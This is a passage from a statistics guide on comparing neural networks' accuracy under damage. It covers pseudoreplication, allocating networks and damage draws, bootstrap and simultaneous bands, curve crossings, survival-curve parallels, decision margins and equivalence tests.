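The first three rows use the same number of damage tests, but the standard error falls as the tests cover more networks. The last row shows how far extra draws alone can reduce the standard error for five networks. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) found a similar limit when testing trained models. The standard deviation of a single run's score was 0.0142 with four samples per problem, and even unlimited samples would only have reduced it to 0.0053.

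### Why fifty draws on one network are not enough

Suppose an experimenter trains one network with dropout and one without, damages each 50 times, and finds that their average accuracies differ by 5 percentage points. Based on the spread across the damage draws alone, the standard error is 0.85 points for each average and 1.2 points for the gap. The gap looks more than four standard errors wide, which would be overwhelming evidence.

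But two networks trained by the same method would also differ. When that variation is included, the standard error of the gap is 4.4 points, and a gap of at least 5 points would occur about one time in four even if dropout had no effect. The draws show that these two networks differ, which is enough for an engineer who only has to choose between them, but they don't show that dropout caused the difference.

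The general mistake, called pseudoreplication, is counting related measurements as if they were independent. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) gives the example of a researcher who simulates a million data packets in one run and claims a sample size of a million. The safe remedy is to reduce each independent run to one number and calculate the uncertainty from those numbers. For a claim about a training method, that means one number per network.

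Pseudoreplication can also happen with several networks. If the experimenter treats five networks with ten draws each as 50 independent results, the calculated variance is too small by a factor of about

1 + (K − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between networks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) gives this formula for repeated runs on coding problems. In the example, ρ is 0.0009/0.0045 = 0.2, so the factor is 2.8.

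### Choosing the number of networks and draws

A small pilot experiment can estimate both standard deviations. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) describes the calculation for repeated runs and evaluations, and it carries over to networks and damage draws:

1. Calculate the variance between draws within each network, then average these variances over the networks. Suppose the result is 0.0036.
2. Calculate the variance of the network averages. Suppose it is 0.00126.
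3. Subtract the part that the draws contribute to each average, 0.0036/10 = 0.00036. The remaining 0.0009 is the variance between networks.

The result can be negative if the averages differ less than they would from the draws alone. *The Resolution Hypothesis* reports negative results as zero, which happened in 9 of its 117 cases. A zero doesn't prove the networks are identical, especially in a small pilot. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes three training runs as the minimum for separating sources of variance and warns that the resulting shares are imprecise.

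The best number of draws depends on cost. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* derives a formula for dividing a budget between problems and runs. Applied to networks and draws, it becomes

K = √(σ²(draws)/σ²(networks) × cost of training a network/cost of one damage test)

If training a network takes as much compute as 100 damage tests, the example gives √(4 × 100) = 20 draws per network. If training took less compute, it would be better to use more networks with fewer draws each.

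The number of networks depends on the smallest gap worth detecting. Huang gives an approximate formula for the gap that a test at the usual 5% significance level would detect 80% of the time:

Detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √((s₁² + s₂²)/N)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the network averages for the two methods. With ten draws per network, both are 0.035 in the example. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about eight networks per method, and a 2-point gap takes about 50. The formula slightly underestimates N when N is small.

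Reducing a curve to a yes-or-no result can greatly increase the number of training runs an experiment needs. Reveron-Fonseca estimated that detecting a 10-point gap in final success took 11 pairs of training runs. Detecting a 10-point gap in the share of runs that "acquired" the task took 93 pairs, because 76% of the variation in that yes-or-no result came from randomness in the evaluation. A result such as "tolerates 30% damage" could have the same problem if many networks are close to the threshold.

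There is no easy way to avoid training more networks. Huang tried to narrow the intervals by adjusting for each network's loss early in training. With 50 networks per architecture, this narrowed eight of the nine intervals, by at most 9%, but with ten networks per architecture it widened all nine.

### Pairing the measurements

An experimenter can sometimes remove shared variation by measuring two methods under the same conditions and analysing the differences. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) used identical random starting samples for both sides of a comparison, so that variation between the samples cancelled out. In a damage experiment, the two methods could share test images, starting weights or the choice of severed connections.

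Pairing helps only if the paired results are positively correlated. If the network averages have a standard deviation of 0.035 under each method and a correlation of 0.5, the gap measured from five pairs has a standard error of 0.016, compared with 0.022 without pairing.

Training two networks with the same seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, may not make their scores correlated. Reveron-Fonseca trained two architectures on the same 30 seeds, and their success rates had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points. If the paired scores were uncorrelated, their differences would have a standard deviation of about 12.0 points. The published interval implies about 12.2, so pairing by seed seems not to have helped. Severing the same connections in two separately trained networks may not help either, because the same connection can have a different function in each. Pairing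 is more promising for two versions of one network, such as the original and a copy that was trained further.

Testing both methods on the same items is nearly always worthwhile because a hard image lowers both scores. But some items favour one method, and training more networks doesn't average that out. For a 95% interval of ±5 points, Reveron-Fonseca needed 21 pairs of runs for a claim about the 64 maps in the test, and 178 for a claim about new maps. For the claim about new maps, adding maps would have been far more efficient than adding runs.

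### Intervals for the area between curves

For the signed area between curves, the experimenter can calculate the average accuracy over the chosen range for each network and then compare the two sets of averages. Suppose five networks per method give these results:

| | Average accuracy of each network | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 0.66, 0.68, 0.70, 0.71, 0.73 | 0.696 |
| Method 2 | 0.62, 0.63, 0.64, 0.66, 0.67 | 0.644 |

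The gap is 0.052, with a standard error of 0.015. Welch's method, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, gives a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.088. Method 1 probably does better on average over this range, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

Scores without a convenient formula, such as tolerated severity, call for the bootstrap, which imitates new experiments by resampling the old one:

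1. Draw five networks at random from Method 1's five, allowing repeats, and do the same for Method 2.
2. Keep each chosen network's whole damage curve, with all its draws.
3. Calculate the score for each method and the difference between them.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

A network that does unusually well at 20% damage will probably do well at 25% too, and resampling whole networks preserves this connection. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) computes its intervals by resampling whole seeds, where each seed is a complete repetition of the experiment. Krishnamachari warns that bootstrap intervals become too narrow with fewer than about eight units to resample. For the mean of five networks, a simple bootstrap interval is typically about a third narrower than one from the standard t formula, so the t formula is safer.

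The unsigned area, which counts every difference as positive, is harder to handle because its measured value is positive even when two methods have identical true curves. If the gap at each severity has a standard error of 0.02, the measured unsigned gap between such curves will average about 0.016. *Comparing regression curves* (Bastian, Dette and colleagues, 2023) shows that the ordinary bootstrap may also fail if the true curves coincide over a whole stretch. Damage curves often coincide near the floor, so it is wise to leave that part out.

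### Bands for a whole curve

An ordinary 95% interval applies to one severity chosen in advance. If an experimenter calculates intervals at ten severities and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one misses the true gap is about 40%. Errors at neighbouring severities are usually correlated, which lowers this chance, but it will still be above 5%.

A simultaneous band has a 95% chance of containing the true gap at every severity in the range. *Analysing kinematic data from recreational runners using functional data analysis* (2024) builds such bands by resampling whole runners. For damage curves, the experimenter can resample whole networks and find the largest error on each resampled curve, measured in standard errors. The value that 95% of these largest errors stay below is the multiplier, and the band extends that many standard errors either side of the estimated gap at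 each severity. For ten severities with independent errors, the multiplier is about 2.8 instead of the usual 2.0.

If the band for the gap lies above zero throughout, the first method is better at every severity tested. If it lies above zero over one range of severities and below zero over another, the curves cross. A band that contains zero everywhere does not prove that the curves are the same.

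A similar band can test whether two curves have the same shape. *Beyond average warming* (2026) removes the average difference between two daily temperature curves before checking whether the band contains zero throughout. The same test on damage curves would show whether two methods lose accuracy in different ways or one is just better by a constant amount.

### How precisely a crossing can be located

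The uncertainty in a crossing's position depends on the angle at which the curves meet. For a small error,

Standard error of the position ≈ standard error of the gap/slope of the gap

The accuracy curves of networks A and B from the earlier example cross at about 28% damage, where the gap between them changes by 1.2 points per percentage point of damage. If the gap has a standard error of 2 points, the crossing point has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so its 95% interval runs from about 25% to 32%. If the gap changed by only 0.2 points per percentage point of damage, the crossing point's standard error would be 10 percentage points and the interval would cover most of the tested range.

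*A Toolkit for the Study of Treatment-Effect Discontinuities* (Baldi Antognini and Verme, 2026) applies the same principle to cumulative distributions, such as the share of people below each level of income. In simulations with 500 people in each of two groups, the method detected a steep crossing 94% of the time, but a crossing with a slope about 3.5 times smaller only 22% of the time. When the true curves didn't cross, it still found a crossing in 14% of the simulations. These false alarms almost disappeared with 2,000 or more people per group. The exact rates don't apply to damage curves, but experiments with five or ten networks are also likely to miss flat crossings and to find false ones.

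The bootstrap can also give an interval for the position where the average curves cross. The experimenter resamples whole networks, records the crossing position each time, and takes the middle 95% of the positions. *Identification of changes in gene expression* (2024), a study of when gene activity changes, kept only the resamples that had as many separate periods of change as the original data. Applying that rule to crossings could hide doubt about whether the curves cross at all. If 40% of the resamples contain no crossing, a narrow interval from the other 60% is misleading, so the paper should report both the interval and the share of resamples without a crossing.

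Two curves can also touch without crossing. Where they only touch, the gap between them and the gap's slope are both zero, whereas at an ordinary crossing the slope is not zero. Baldi Antognini and Verme therefore divide the estimated slope by its standard error, after correcting for bias from smoothing. A value beyond about ±2 is evidence of a real crossing. A smaller value is inconclusive, because the curves may still cross where the gap's slope is near zero.

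For damage curves, a simpler test for a crossing is to measure the accuracy gap at one severity on each side of it. With standard errors of 2 points, gaps of +10 points at 20% damage and −25 at 40% establish a crossing, but gaps of +3 and −2 don't, because both confidence intervals include zero. If the experimenter picked the two severities after seeing the curves, the simultaneous band should replace the ordinary intervals. Crossings near chance accuracy deserve little attention, since two networks that are both guessing will swap places at random.

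### Crossing survival curves in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem with survival curves, which show the share of patients still alive over time. They usually compare two curves with the log-rank test, which adds up the differences between actual deaths and the deaths expected if both treatments were equally effective. The test works best when the ratio of the two death rates stays constant. If one treatment is better early on and the other later, the differences can cancel out, and the test may not detect that the curves differ.

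*Statistical Inference Methods for Two Crossing Survival Curves* cites a review of 175 studies, of which 47% had crossing survival curves, and 70% of those still used the log-rank test. *Which test for crossing survival curves?* (Dormuth, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the log-rank test as still the gold standard, although it can have low power when curves cross, and offers a guide to the alternatives.

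One alternative is the restricted mean survival time, which Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, define as average survival up to a specified time. It equals the area under the survival curve up to that time, much like average accuracy over a range of damage. A difference in this measure is easy to interpret, for example as four extra months of life over five years.

But the length of the period, like the range of damage, can change which side has the higher average. Suppose that on one treatment 10% of patients die at once and another 50% of the original group die two years later, while on the other treatment 30% die at once and nobody dies later. Over three years, patients live an average of 2.2 years on the first treatment and 2.1 on the second. Over five years, the averages are 3.0 and 3.5. *A simulation study comparing the power of nine tests* leaves out tests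 that rely on one fixed time because a poor choice of time can make them miss real differences.

Researchers can test the same network at every severity of damage, whereas they can observe a patient's death only once. This makes it easier to estimate the whole curve for networks and show where the gap changes sign.

### Setting a margin from the intended use

A margin is the smallest difference that would change a decision. There doesn't seem to be an agreed margin for differences in degradation rate, although some branches of engineering may have their own. A universal figure would make little sense, because how much a lost point of accuracy matters depends on what the network does.

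If the expected severity is known, the margin can be calculated from the cost of mistakes. Suppose a network sorts 10,000 parcels a day and each mistake costs 10 cents. One percentage point of accuracy is worth $10 a day, or $3,650 a year. If switching to another network costs $7,300 and must pay for itself within a year, the margin is 2 points at the expected severity. When severity varies between devices, the same calculation can use average accuracy, weighted by how likely each severity is.

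The margin can also be expressed as how much more damage a network tolerates. If a device loses 2% of its connections each year, a network that tolerates 4 percentage points more damage lasts about two years longer. The manufacturer can compare those extra years with the cost of replacing the device.

The same accuracy margin can correspond to very different amounts of damage. Where accuracy falls by 4 points per percentage point of damage, a 2-point margin corresponds to half a percentage point of damage. On a plateau where accuracy falls by only 0.1 points per percentage point, the same margin corresponds to 20 percentage points. Near a cliff, a small shift in the cliff's position produces a large gap in accuracy, so a margin in how much damage a network tolerates is often more informative.

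*The DURATIONS randomised trial design* (2020) has a useful rule that accounts for uncertainty in such choices. It selects the shortest treatment for which the upper confidence limit on the loss of benefit, compared with the longest treatment, is below the margin. The corresponding rule for damage selects the largest severity at which the upper limit on lost accuracy is acceptable. Suppose a network loses 1 point at 10% damage and 5 points at 20%, each with an interval of ±2 points, and the user can accept a loss of 6. The measured loss at 20% is acceptable, but its upper limit is 7, so the rule allows only 10%. This is sensible for safety, but it also lowers the score of a network that was tested less thoroughly.

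Standardised effect sizes are a poor substitute for a margin. Cohen's d divides the gap by the standard deviation within each group, and by convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In the earlier example, a 5-point gap has a d of 0.75 with one damage draw per network and 1.4 with ten, so the extra draws move it from medium to large even though the gap is still 5 points.

### Testing for equivalence

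A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two networks are equally tolerant, because the experiment may have been too small. Krishnamachari recommends choosing a margin beforehand and checking whether the whole confidence interval lies inside it. With a margin of 3 points, the possible results include:

| 95% interval for the gap, in points | Is there a real difference? | Is it large enough to matter? |
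|---|---|---|
| +4 to +9 | Yes | Yes |
| +1 to +2 | Yes | No |
| −2 to +1 | Unclear | No |
| +1.6 to +8.8 | Yes | Unclear |
| −4 to +8 | Unclear | Unclear |

The fourth row is the earlier comparison of areas. More networks would narrow the interval and might settle whether the gap matters.

*Equivalence of dose response curves* (2015) and *Equivalence of regression curves sharing common parameters* (2019) test whether the largest gap between two whole curves is below a margin. This suits a user who needs a guarantee at every severity. Bastian and colleagues consider it too strict for many purposes, because a large gap in one small region is enough to fail the test. If two curves differ by 20 points over a tenth of the range and coincide elsewhere, the largest gap is 20 points but the average is 2.

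Their own test uses the unsigned area. It fits a formula to each curve, adjusts the fitted curves until the area between them equals the margin, and simulates many experiments from the adjusted curves. The two curves count as equivalent if the measured area is smaller than the areas from about 95% of the simulated experiments. The simulation assumes independent measurement errors. Testing the same network at different severities would break that assumption, so the method needs adapting for damage curves.

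### A procedure for comparing two networks

1. Decide whether the claim is about two particular networks or two training methods. For particular networks, the damage draws and test items supply all the relevant variation. For methods, train several networks with each.
2. Before testing, write down the form of damage, the severity axis and range, whether there will be retraining, the main score and the margin. Base the margin on a cost or a requirement.
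3. Run a pilot with at least three networks per method and about ten draws per network. Use it to estimate the variation and choose N and K. If the required number of networks is unaffordable, settle for a claim about larger gaps.
4. Train and damage the networks under equal conditions, using the same test items. Save the result of every draw.
5. Plot raw accuracy against severity for each network, along with the averages and chance level. Check for unequal baselines, sudden collapses and curves that rise.
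6. Calculate the main score once per network and put an interval on the difference between methods. For two particular networks, base the interval on the draws and test items instead.
7. Put a simultaneous band on the gap across the whole range. If it shows a crossing, report an interval for the position and say which network is better on each side.
8. Compare the interval for the main score with the margin, and report whether the difference is real, whether it matters, or whether the data can't settle one of these questions.
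9. If the results suggested a new range, score or crossing, test it on newly trained networks and fresh damage draws before claiming it.
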